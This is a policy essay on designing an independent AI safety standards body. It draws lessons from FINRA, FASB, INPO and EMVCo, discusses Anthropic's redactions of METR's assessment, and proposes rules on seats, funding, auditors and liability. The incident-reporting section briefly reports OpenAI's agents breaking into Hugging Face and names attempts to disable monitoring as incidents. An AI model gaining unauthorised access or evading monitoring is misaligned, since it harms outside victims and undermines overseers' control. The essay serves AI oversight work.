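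The Cambridge researchers who broke the PIN check on chip cards needed only some cards, a terminal and EMVCo's published specifications. Nobody could have produced METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress without the company's help, because it depended on internal data about training, computing power and unreleased models, and on interviews with staff.

Anthropic allowed this voluntarily, and METR called the access unprecedented. In return, the company could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR wrote that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had kept the right to disclose this, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

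Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other AI developers. That reason is believable and may even be a good one for safety, but a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reason. Readers cannot tell the two cases apart, so they have to trust METR.

An earlier disclosure shows why this matters. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

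The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

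METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

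Anthropic may have acted in good faith, since the estimate was uncertain and the company let critics examine it. But for about three months the public had only the company's own judgement on a close question, and that judgement favoured the company. A standards body run by developers would make many such judgements, most of them without METR's involvement.

### The case for developer control

Developers know the most about their own models, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to test frontier systems has increasingly moved into private companies. A government agency would have trouble hiring those experts back. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* points out that an industry-funded body could pay market wages. The article also argues that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, so a formal process that includes the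 government and outsiders might make their influence easier to see. However, the body it describes would be under federal supervision, which the reported plan for SAFA does not include.

Speed is another advantage. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. Michael Selig, who chairs the US regulator for futures markets, made a similar point about finance in *Keynote Remarks At FINRA 2026 Annual Conference* (2026), calling modern markets too complex and fast-moving for government agencies to oversee alone.

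US courts may slow agencies down further. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, explains that recent Supreme Court decisions make it easier for companies to challenge federal rules. For example, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A developer could spend years contesting a new safety test required by the government, but would be less likely to sue if it had helped to write the test. The article therefore predicts that industry self-regulation will become a main part of US AI governance.

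Speed is a limited argument for an industry body, because competitors have to agree on its standards. EMVCo's owners took more than a decade to move the United States to chip cards. The government can also act without creating a new institution, as it did in June 2026 when it took Anthropic's most advanced models offline.

A better argument is that developers can give one another and evaluators access without waiting for a law. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents that developers use internally. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. So companies can give outsiders useful evidence when they want to. But the pilot also shows that an evaluator can use that evidence without being owned by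 the companies that provide it, which weakens the argument that expertise requires control.

### The nuclear operators' example

The best precedent for developer control comes from nuclear power. US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO inspects and grades each member's plants. Its inspection teams include people from other companies' plants, who can recognize a badly run control room.

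The operators had good reason to take these inspections seriously, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

In the model's terms, each operator bore a larger share of the harm from accidents because one company's accident could close another company's plant. Most US power companies were also local monopolies at the time, so an operator with strict safety standards risked losing few customers. INPO therefore started with milder versions of the two problems that AI developers would have to overcome.

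INPO also had a regulator's backing. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but the plant had not improved enough. The company that ran it replaced its top executives only after the shutdown.

Omarova (2011), in *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, proposed industry-wide self-regulation that would make financial firms directly responsible for protecting the public from crises. But she thought such a system would work only if firms had a sense of shared fate, and competing banks do not acquire one just by joining the same organisation.

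AI developers are only partly exposed to one another's problems. The government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 also affected OpenAI, which then agreed to limit its own next release. Without a credible threat of government action, customers who lost confidence in one developer after an accident could move to a competitor, which would profit as a result.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is good evidence that companies can inspect one another rigorously and improve an industry's safety. But INPO has a regulator behind it, so it is poor evidence that a body without one would work. Developers who cite INPO in support of self-regulation would have to accept a regulator with the power to shut them down.

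### The case against developer control

Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, draws nearly the opposite lesson from finance. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) accepts that self-regulatory organisations could be part of AI regulation but says they can never be all of it. He warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

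Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that wanted to sell a bundle of mortgages chose a credit-rating agency and paid it for the rating, so an agency that gave harsh ratings risked losing the bank's business. Nguyen and colleagues consider this the closest parallel to AI companies paying for their own evaluators. The agencies were separate companies with expert staff and reputations to protect, but that wasn't enough to make their ratings reliable.

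Stockbrokers' self-regulation has lasted much longer, but the government has become more involved in it. The Cato Institute (2026), which is usually suspicious of regulation, describes how federal officials came to set more of the rules and review more of the self-regulatory bodies' decisions. Congress expanded the SEC's authority over these bodies in 1975 after gaps in their performance. Cato considers some of this expansion justified, partly because a private body that can expel a company from its industry has a great deal of power.

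Cato sees the same danger in AI. If the law required frontier developers to obtain certification, a private body could decide whether a competitor's model reached the market. Developers that let anyone download their models' weights would be especially vulnerable. A standard could, for example, require every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within 24 hours. Google could do this by switching the model off on its own servers, but a company that had released its model's weights could not, because thousands of copies would be on other people's computers.

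This rule would have a real safety purpose, since nobody can recall a dangerous open model, but it would also remove a cheaper competitor. The owners of a standards body might therefore be too lax about requirements that are expensive for themselves and too strict about those that mainly hurt others. The simple model doesn't include this possibility, because in it strictness costs every company the same.

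Voluntary agreements with the government can leave developers with just as much discretion. Wheeler objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (October 2026) that President Trump's AI accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

### Promises kept and broken

Developers have been making voluntary safety commitments since 2023, so critics can point to a record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments, based on what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

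A company that scored zero may still have had excellent security for its weights and not disclosed it, which would be sensible if the details could help a thief. Outsiders could not tell such a company from one that had done nothing, so the study is better evidence that the commitments were unverifiable than that the companies broke them.

In 2026 Anthropic gave up a guarantee about the safety of its new releases that *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* calls "industry-leading". The article attributes the lack of AI safety to competition. The model predicts that a company will behave this way when strictness loses it sales, so the episode partly supports a common standard. A company that drops a promise because its rivals never made one might keep it if all of them were bound by it.

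Other failures had little to do with competition. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content. The gap affected its protection against known chemical and biological weapons, and the company didn't notice it at the time. Disclosing it was honest, and many companies might not have done so. But for most of a year, Anthropic could have said sincerely that the safeguard was working.

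Outsiders have also found weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what the company's February risk report said about automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and its questions were not detailed enough to reveal much about the overall risk.

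A common standard would not prevent errors like these if the companies still checked themselves. It might even hide them, because a company that had passed an official industry test would have less reason to look again.

Critics of self-regulation still have to say what should happen until a public regulator exists. The administration's plan for a supervised regulator has stalled, and Congress has not created one. If developers were not allowed to agree on a standard in the meantime, each would choose its own level of strictness, which is 2.5 in the model.

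The industry's standard could prevent a better one. Raising strictness from 2.5 to 5 would be a large improvement, but it would do harm if it led legislators to abandon a law that would have required 8. The White House reportedly wanted Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree first, so a weak agreement among the three could lead to further regulation or prevent it.

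## Independence and comment rules an AI standards body would need

AI developers could pay for a standards body and lend it their experts without controlling it. FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers, and FASB, which writes US accounting standards, already work partly this way. Both get most of their money from companies their rules affect. FINRA reserves half its board seats for public members, and FASB's members give up their outside jobs. Even so, FINRA's examiners missed two enormous frauds, and Enron used loopholes in FASB's rules to hide its debts. An AI body would need stronger rules than either.

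### Thirty seats

Suppose an AI standards body has 30 voting seats. Developers hold at most 10, which meets ANSI's one-third criterion, and a standard needs 20 votes to pass.

The developers have to persuade 10 members who don't work for them to pass a weak standard. The other 20 members can pass a strict one even if all the developers oppose it.

The protection against blocking is fragile, though, because all 20 outsiders have to agree. One who votes no, abstains or misses the meeting hands the developers a victory. Counting only the votes cast would not fix this, since 19 votes out of 29 is 65.5%, just short of two-thirds. The body could let each member name an alternate, which deals with absences, or it could lower the threshold:

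| Votes needed to pass | Outsiders who must join all 10 developers to pass a standard | Outsiders who must join them to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 5 |
| 18 | 8 | 3 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 21 | 11 | 0 |

A lower threshold makes a strict standard harder to block but a weak one easier to pass. The body could use both ends of the range, requiring 16 votes to tighten a standard and 20 to loosen it. This would suit safety rules, because developers can usually carry on as before when a proposal fails. But it would lead to arguments over which threshold applies. For example, if a draft replaces one long test with two short ones, people could reasonably disagree about whether it is stricter.

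Suppose that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hold 10 seats each. Any two of them could pass a standard over the third's objection, while a hundred hospitals that objected would have no votes. Adding nine seats for outsiders would not change the result when the developers agreed, because they would still have 30 of the 39 votes.

The cap should cover every company that builds frontier models, including start-ups and developers of open models. Reserving perhaps four of the 10 seats for these smaller companies would make it harder for the largest three to write rules that mainly hurt their rivals. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes that developers elect representatives instead of getting a seat each, which would also limit any one company's influence over the rules.

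### Choosing the other twenty

The outside seats should go mainly to people who would suffer from a weak standard or could recognise one. For example, hospitals, banks and other likely targets of attack might have six seats, independent researchers five, public interest organisations five and allied governments four. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reserving seats for public interest organisations and allied governments from the start, partly because allies will hesitate to accept the verdicts of an industry-funded American body.

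Someone has to appoint the independent board members. At FINRA, brokerage firms elect seven board members, and the board appoints the rest from candidates chosen by its nominating committee. This keeps politicians out, but a board that picks its successors can slowly become more sympathetic to the industry. FINRA requires that its public governors have no material business relationship with a brokerage, but the 11 public governors include a former chief financial officer of Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. They may be excellent overseers because they know how such firms work. But a rule that covers only current relationships would also allow a board whose public members had all spent their careers in the industry.

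Government appointment avoids that problem, but a president of either party could fill the board with allies. In January 2026, the chair of the SEC announced new members for the board that oversees company auditors. Jacobin, a socialist magazine critical of the administration, describes them in *Donald Trump Is Kneecapping Corporate Oversight* (2026) as Trump loyalists and former executives of companies they would now oversee.

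Thomas proposes that a mostly independent committee nominate outside members. Each nominee would then need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independent members. This should produce members whom developers respect, but if developers had 10 seats, five of them could block any candidate. They would probably use that power to exclude their harshest critics, even though those critics are sometimes right.

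A safer rule would let each outside group nominate its own members and let governments veto a nominee without choosing a replacement. If several governments shared the veto, none could fill the seats with its supporters. A founding committee would have to appoint the first members, and developers should have only a minority of its votes too.

Members should also have no jobs, shares, consulting work, research grants or free computing from a developer while they serve, or in the two years before or after. Suppose a company gives a professor's laboratory $200,000 worth of free access to its models. Even if the company never asks her for a favour, she knows it can end the access.

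Rules this strict would exclude some of the best-qualified people. Paul Christiano, whom SAFA's founders considered as a scientific adviser, would be ineligible because he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The body could still take his advice without giving him a vote. It would also have to pay its outside members, because otherwise only people with rich employers could afford to serve.

### FINRA

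FINRA is the model for both Hassabis's proposal and, according to Stan, SAFA. FINRA's board has 11 public members, 10 industry members and the chief executive, so the two sides tie if the chief executive votes with the industry.

FINRA's power comes mainly from compulsory membership. A US brokerage must join, so expulsion can put it out of business. From 2004 to 2008, FINRA and its predecessors expelled an average of 21 firms a year and banned 433 people from the industry. Compulsory membership also protects FINRA's income, because a brokerage that resents an investigation cannot take its fees elsewhere. FINRA's budget is roughly $1.5 billion, largely from fees on the firms it regulates, according to PIABA's *Critics Slam Finra's Industry Tilt At House Hearing*.

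FINRA also cannot impose whatever its board approves. Under the U.S. Code (2010), a self-regulatory organisation must send each proposed rule to the SEC, which publishes it and accepts comments from anyone interested. The rule generally takes effect only if the SEC approves it. The SEC can stop a rule that favours the industry, though the review adds time and gives the administration of the day some influence.

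Despite these protections, FINRA missed the frauds of Allen Stanford and Bernard Madoff. Bowsher, Brown and colleagues (2009) investigated why in the *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program*.

Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources gave FINRA's predecessor credible warnings about the certificates of deposit that Stanford's firm was selling. One was a five-page letter from the SEC, which called the returns "too good to be true". Examiners in Dallas ended their inquiry early because they were unsure whether they had authority over offshore certificates. The firm paid a $10,000 fine for misleading advertising. Customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004 and $7.2 billion by the time the SEC shut the scheme down in 2009.

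Madoff kept his fraudulent business on a separate floor and left it off the forms he gave FINRA. Routine examinations missed it because examiners relied mainly on what firms told them. Investors lost an estimated $64 billion. Bowsher and colleagues urged FINRA to end its "virtual total reliance" on data from the firms and to check that data against outside sources such as unaffiliated banks.

Similarly, if a developer said it had trained no new frontier model since June, an AI auditor could check this against the cloud provider's records or the data centre's electricity use. The Stanford case also suggests that the body's authority should be broad and clearly written. Otherwise, an examiner who finds a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally might decide it is someone else's responsibility.

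FINRA also has critics who think it is too powerful. At a House hearing in March 2026, lawmakers from both parties questioned whether it should exist at all (Rozen, 2026, *Lawmakers Question Finra's Authority as Investor Group Warns of Arbitration Changes*). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that FINRA enforces federal law, so the Constitution's rules for appointing federal officers should apply to the people who run it. The Cato Institute points to similar objections in lawsuits over a private horse racing authority. It warns that proposals for an AI version of FINRA often combine rule-writing, auditing and punishment, which raise different constitutional problems. An AI body with all of FINRA's powers could spend its first years defending itself against constitutional lawsuits.

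### FASB

A body that only writes standards would face fewer of these objections. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) decides how US companies must report their finances, but it does not inspect or punish them. The trustees of a separate foundation appoint its seven members, who work full-time and serve five-year terms.

FASB once depended partly on voluntary contributions from accountants and companies. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes public companies above a certain size fund FASB through a yearly levy based on their stock-market value, even if they oppose a new accounting rule. Congress also set conditions for the SEC to recognise a body's standards. According to NTIA's *Financial Assurance*, the SEC must find, among other things, that the body can improve financial reporting and investor protection.

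Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke, thinks FASB is still too close to the people who use its rules. Accountants and people who prepare company accounts hold most of its seats, and investors have waited decades for some of the changes they want, according to Duke Law School's *Private ordering* (2026). FASB's standards also take effect without final approval from the SEC.

Enron used gaps in the accounting rules to hide billions of dollars in potential liabilities. Lehman Brothers used another rule to hide tens of billions before it went bankrupt in 2008, six years after Congress created the levy that funds the accounting rule-maker. Secure funding evidently does not guarantee that a standards body will close loopholes in time.

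Schwarcz would give investors more seats and require the SEC to approve each standard. He also considers whether companies should have to depart from the accounting rules when following them would mislead investors. An AI standard should include a similar duty. If a model passes every required test but the developer's own staff have seen it help with a biological weapon, the developer should have to report this and not be able to rely on the pass.

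### Two designs from 2026

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that accounting offers the best model for AI. In his view, developers already have much of the machinery of regulation, including published safety frameworks and tests by outsiders, but they cannot create independent proof that they followed their own procedures. He proposes a written standard and a corps of auditors to check each developer against it.

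His main example is the international counterpart of FASB. Professional accounting bodies founded it in 1973, and for about 25 years it was, in his words, "a club". The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001, the members of its standard-setting board became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and began taking salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009, a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

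This history is encouraging for anyone who expects AI developers to control SAFA at first. Governments could refuse to rely on its standards until the developers gave up control. But the accounting body took almost three decades to change, and AI developers might do a lot of damage in that time.

Gadinis prefers a private body to a federal agency because of *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court decision from June 2026. After that decision, he writes, every agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Thomas also argues that a private board is now more independent than an agency, because the president cannot dismiss the board's members.

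Nguyen and colleagues, whose proposal appeared in July, worry more about the developers' influence. They would divide the work into three parts, each with its own institution and money:

| Work | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Defining what "safe" and "tested" mean | A neutral standards body | Only sources outside the AI industry |
| Building shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons | AI developers |
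| Evaluating models | Public-interest institutions, such as RAND working with the Center for Democracy & Technology | Not specified, but developers would commit money and access together for several years |

A developer could then pay for better testing software without gaining any influence over the pass mark. However, three institutions would have to coordinate. If the standards body changed a threshold, for example, the engineers might have to rebuild a test before the evaluators could use it.

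The proposed ban on industry money for writing standards is stricter than FASB's levy. It would remove the suspicion that a standards writer was protecting the source of her salary. But the money would have to come from legislators, who can cut it, or from philanthropists, some of whom might own shares in AI companies. A levy set in law seems more dependable, provided developers cannot change the rate or withhold payment.

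Thomas suggests collecting the levy from companies that sell computing power, as a percentage of spending with a legal minimum and maximum. In an invented example, a levy of 0.02% on $500 billion of computing would raise $100 million a year, more than 30 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025. That would pay for 100 AI engineers at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million each. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell much of this computing power, so they would still pay a large share, but they could not threaten to stop paying.

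### Who can demand a standard

Balanced seats and honest funding would not help an AI standards body if nobody drafted the most important rule. EMVCo's owners can decline any project that outsiders propose.

Thomas's proposed remedy combines powers that two US regulators already have. A government supervisor could ask the body for a rule on a given subject by a legal deadline, and write the rule itself if the body failed to respond adequately. Developers would then have a good reason to cooperate, since they would usually prefer a rule they had helped draft. The supervisor would also decide which models count as frontier, starting with those trained using at least 10^26 operations, so that incumbents could not set the definition to suit themselves.

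A supervisor could use this power for political ends, so Thomas would limit the power to listed subjects, require public comment and written reasons, and let courts settle disputes. In a body without a supervisor, any 10 of the 30 members could be allowed to start a draft. Developers could do this too, but their draft would still need votes from outside their group.

### Comments from people who pay nothing

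Everyone should be able to read every draft for free, unless publishing it would be dangerous. EMVCo's fees from outsiders total less than $3 million a year, so a levy could easily replace them.

Secrecy has already caused complaints in AI. In August 2026, the White House discussed its framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Critics feared this would give some companies a head start. Representative Lori Trahan said AI governance belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

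A reasonable timetable might allow 60 days for comments on a major draft, 45 days for the body to answer them, 30 days for comments on the revised text and 14 days for the vote. The total of 149 days is slow by the standards of AI, but it would give a hospital association time to consult its members and hire an expert.

The body should publish the comments it receives and explain why it rejects any point. One person could use AI to submit 10,000 differently worded versions of the same complaint, so the body should answer each distinct point once, however many people make it. If it groups comments carelessly, it could overlook a good objection by putting it with bad ones, but the objection's author could use the published comments to prove that this had happened.

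Unlike EMVCo, the body should also publish its votes, with each member's name and reasons. It might need an override for emergencies, but whenever it uses one, it should publish the vote count, the objections and its reply on the same day. Named votes would expose members to pressure, though those with no financial ties to developers would have less to fear from developers.

People who think the body broke its own rules need a way to appeal. A panel of three people who had no part in the draft, and whom the board could not dismiss, could hear appeals within 30 days. The standard could stay in force until the panel decided, so that nobody could use an appeal to delay it. The panel should also hear disputes about what a standard means, so that a developer's employee cannot quietly interpret it against a competitor.

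### Tests that cannot be published

Suppose the body writes a test with questions about making a virus more dangerous. Publishing the questions may help a terrorist, and developers can then train their models to pass. But if the body keeps the whole standard secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the test is any good.

The body could publish the type of danger a test covers, the number of questions, the pass mark and the safeguards that a failure would trigger. A review panel with security clearance would see the questions. It might have nine members, at most three of them employed by developers. The panel would publish a summary showing, for example, how many objections its members raised, how many the body accepted, and whether anyone still thought the test was too easy.

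Nguyen and colleagues recommend a similar division for test results. The public would see ratings, developers would receive confidential findings about their models, and the details of dangerous capabilities would be classified. A small cleared group inside the intelligence agencies would use its knowledge of real threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write them. Nguyen and colleagues want these arrangements in place before the first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

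The panel could also review commercial secrets, such as the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's published assessment. It could read the full text and report whether each deletion was justified. It should also set a date, perhaps a year later, to reconsider whether the material still has to be secret.

Requiring security clearance would make the panel less diverse. Thomas notes that foreign nationals cannot obtain the clearances needed for sensitive tests, which conflicts with involving allied governments fully in the work. Allies could appoint people with clearance from their own governments, but the United States would still have to agree to share the information. Critics of the government may also find clearance hard to get. The panel's summary should therefore state which groups were not represented.

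### Emergency rules that expire

A timetable of 149 days is too slow if someone finds a way to make several leading models write working cyberattacks. The body needs a way to adopt an interim standard quickly, with perhaps 16 votes and a few days' notice.

If an interim standard took effect on 15 March and lasted 180 days, it would lapse on 11 September unless the body approved it through the full process. Staff who published a draft on the first day would have 31 days to spare. The deadline would prevent a hurried rule from becoming permanent without review. It would also limit the damage if the rule proved useless, or if large developers had used the emergency to burden a competitor.

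Developers might respond by trying to delay the final vote until a useful interim rule expired. The body should therefore have to hold the vote before the rule expires and publish the names of members who do not take part. It should not be able to renew the same interim rule repeatedly, because that would make the full process optional.

Permanent standards will also become outdated. Nguyen and colleagues advise the body to certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, rather than one model on one day, and to admit that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. Certifying procedures and monitoring would suit systems that change every few weeks. But a developer can follow good procedures and still produce a dangerous model, so tests of the model itself remain necessary.

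### Auditors whom developers cannot choose

On 29 September 2026, leading AI executives signed a "morally binding" accord with President Trump. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. A company could therefore choose a friendly auditor and ignore the findings without breaking the accord.

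The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. An auditor could then criticise OpenAI without worrying about losing OpenAI's business. OpenAI could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, such as one who had recently worked for Google, but could not ask for a more lenient auditor.

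The clearinghouse should also control the dismissal of auditors. Assigning them for fixed three-year terms would give them time to learn how a developer works without letting them build a career on one client. However, the clearinghouse may choose a firm that knows less about the model than the one the developer would have picked, and there may be too few qualified auditors at first. The federation's proposed fees are voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide could decline to take part unless a law or a customer required it.

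Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter accreditation, but the question is good. The clearinghouse could have a second firm repeat a random tenth of the audits, and could withdraw accreditation from firms that kept missing serious problems.

Auditors also need guaranteed access. Nguyen and colleagues would put a developer's funding and its promise of access into a single multi-year agreement that also covers unreleased models. The developer would then be unable to quietly withdraw access after a bad report.

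### Counting accidents

A standards body cannot tell whether its rules work unless it knows how often things go wrong, so its definition of an incident matters. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* concludes that the EU's definition of a serious incident for AI systems would probably not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because "property" seems to mean physical objects and the agents did no physical damage. The European Commission has recognised the mismatch in its guidelines for AI models.

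An AI standard should define incidents by what the model did as well as by the damage. Unauthorised access to an outside computer or an attempt to disable monitoring would count even if it caused no damage. California already requires the largest developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, according to Gadinis, but a shorter deadline would make sense when other companies may be in danger.

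Victims, cloud providers and developers' own employees should be able to report incidents directly, so that developers are not the only source. Auditors could then compare these reports with the developer's. If a company reported three incidents and outsiders reported 12, the company would have to explain the difference.

The body should publish incident totals regularly, as the Federal Reserve does every two years with losses from debit card fraud. Comparisons would need care, because a popular model will cause more incidents than an obscure one even if it is safer. A company that looks hard for problems will also find more of them.

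### What could replace the liability shift

Merchants adopted chip terminals because the card networks could make them pay for counterfeit fraud. A voluntary AI standard would need some other way to make non-compliance expensive.

Liability law is the closest counterpart. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, which loses $10 million and sues the developer. A California bill, SB-813, proposed to protect developers from such claims if they followed the standards of a private body licensed by the state's attorney general (The Dispatch). Legislators could instead put the burden of proof on developers that ignored the standard:

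| Legal rule | If the developer met the standard | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The hospital must prove that the developer was at fault | The hospital must prove that the developer was at fault |
| Shield, as in SB-813 | The hospital cannot recover its loss | The hospital must prove that the developer was at fault |
| Reversed burden | The hospital must prove that the developer was at fault | The developer pays unless it proves that the standard would have made no difference |

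The shield would attract developers quickly, but it would leave the hospital with the loss. Developers that had met the standard would have little financial reason to do more, and if they controlled the standard, they could gain immunity by setting a weak one. The reversed burden is closer to what the card networks did, because it penalises the party that did not adopt the safer practice. Reversing the burden would need legislation, and small developers might pay to settle weak claims they could not afford to fight.

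Shareholders could add pressure for independent audits. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now promotes such audits, argued in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) that a listed AI company could face investor lawsuits or SEC action if it failed to use auditors and its share price collapsed after an accident. This pressure would protect the public only indirectly, since an accident can hurt many people without moving the share price much.

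Thomas proposes that federal agencies buy AI only from companies that follow approved standards. The president could order this without waiting for Congress, so it could start sooner than a rule that needs legislation, but the next president could reverse it. It would matter most to developers that want government contracts.

Insurers might charge more to cover a developer that had failed an audit. But they set prices using past losses, and frontier AI has produced few large ones. They also cap payouts, so they would bear little of the cost of the worst accidents.

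Control over access to computing is the closest equivalent to a card network's power over merchants. Thomas would prohibit cloud companies from offering a foreign model until the standards body had certified the version on sale in the United States. Congress could apply the same rule to American models. Most small developers depend on the cloud, so they would have to comply. But Google runs its own data centres and competes with many of its cloud customers. If cloud companies enforced the standard by private agreement, Google could cut off its rivals without facing the same risk. A public authority should therefore decide which models cloud companies may offer, and apply the same rules to those companies' own models.

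### Minimum rules

| Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Developers hold at most 10 of 30 votes, and a standard needs 20 to pass | Developers pass a weak standard or block a strict one alone |
| Outside groups nominate the other 20 members, who have no financial ties to developers | Developers choose or reward the people who oversee them |
| A levy set in law pays for the body | A developer cuts off money after an unwelcome decision |
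| A supervisor or any 10 members can demand a draft | Nobody writes a requirement that developers dislike |
| Anyone can read drafts free and has 60 days to comment | Outsiders see the design only when it is too late to change |
| The body publishes comments, reasons, votes and overrides | A standard passes over objections that the public never sees |
| An independent panel hears appeals | The people who wrote a standard judge complaints about it |
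| A panel with security clearance reviews secret material and publishes a summary | Secrecy hides a weak test, or publication helps an attacker |
| Interim standards lapse after 180 days without a full review | A hurried rule becomes permanent |
| A clearinghouse assigns, pays and dismisses auditors | Developers shop for a lenient auditor |
| Auditors check developers' data and incident reports against outside records | A developer conceals a problem by leaving it out |
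| Developers must report known dangers even if a model passes | A company follows the rules and still misleads the public |
| Law or public purchasing makes non-compliance expensive | Developers ignore the standard when it costs them sales |
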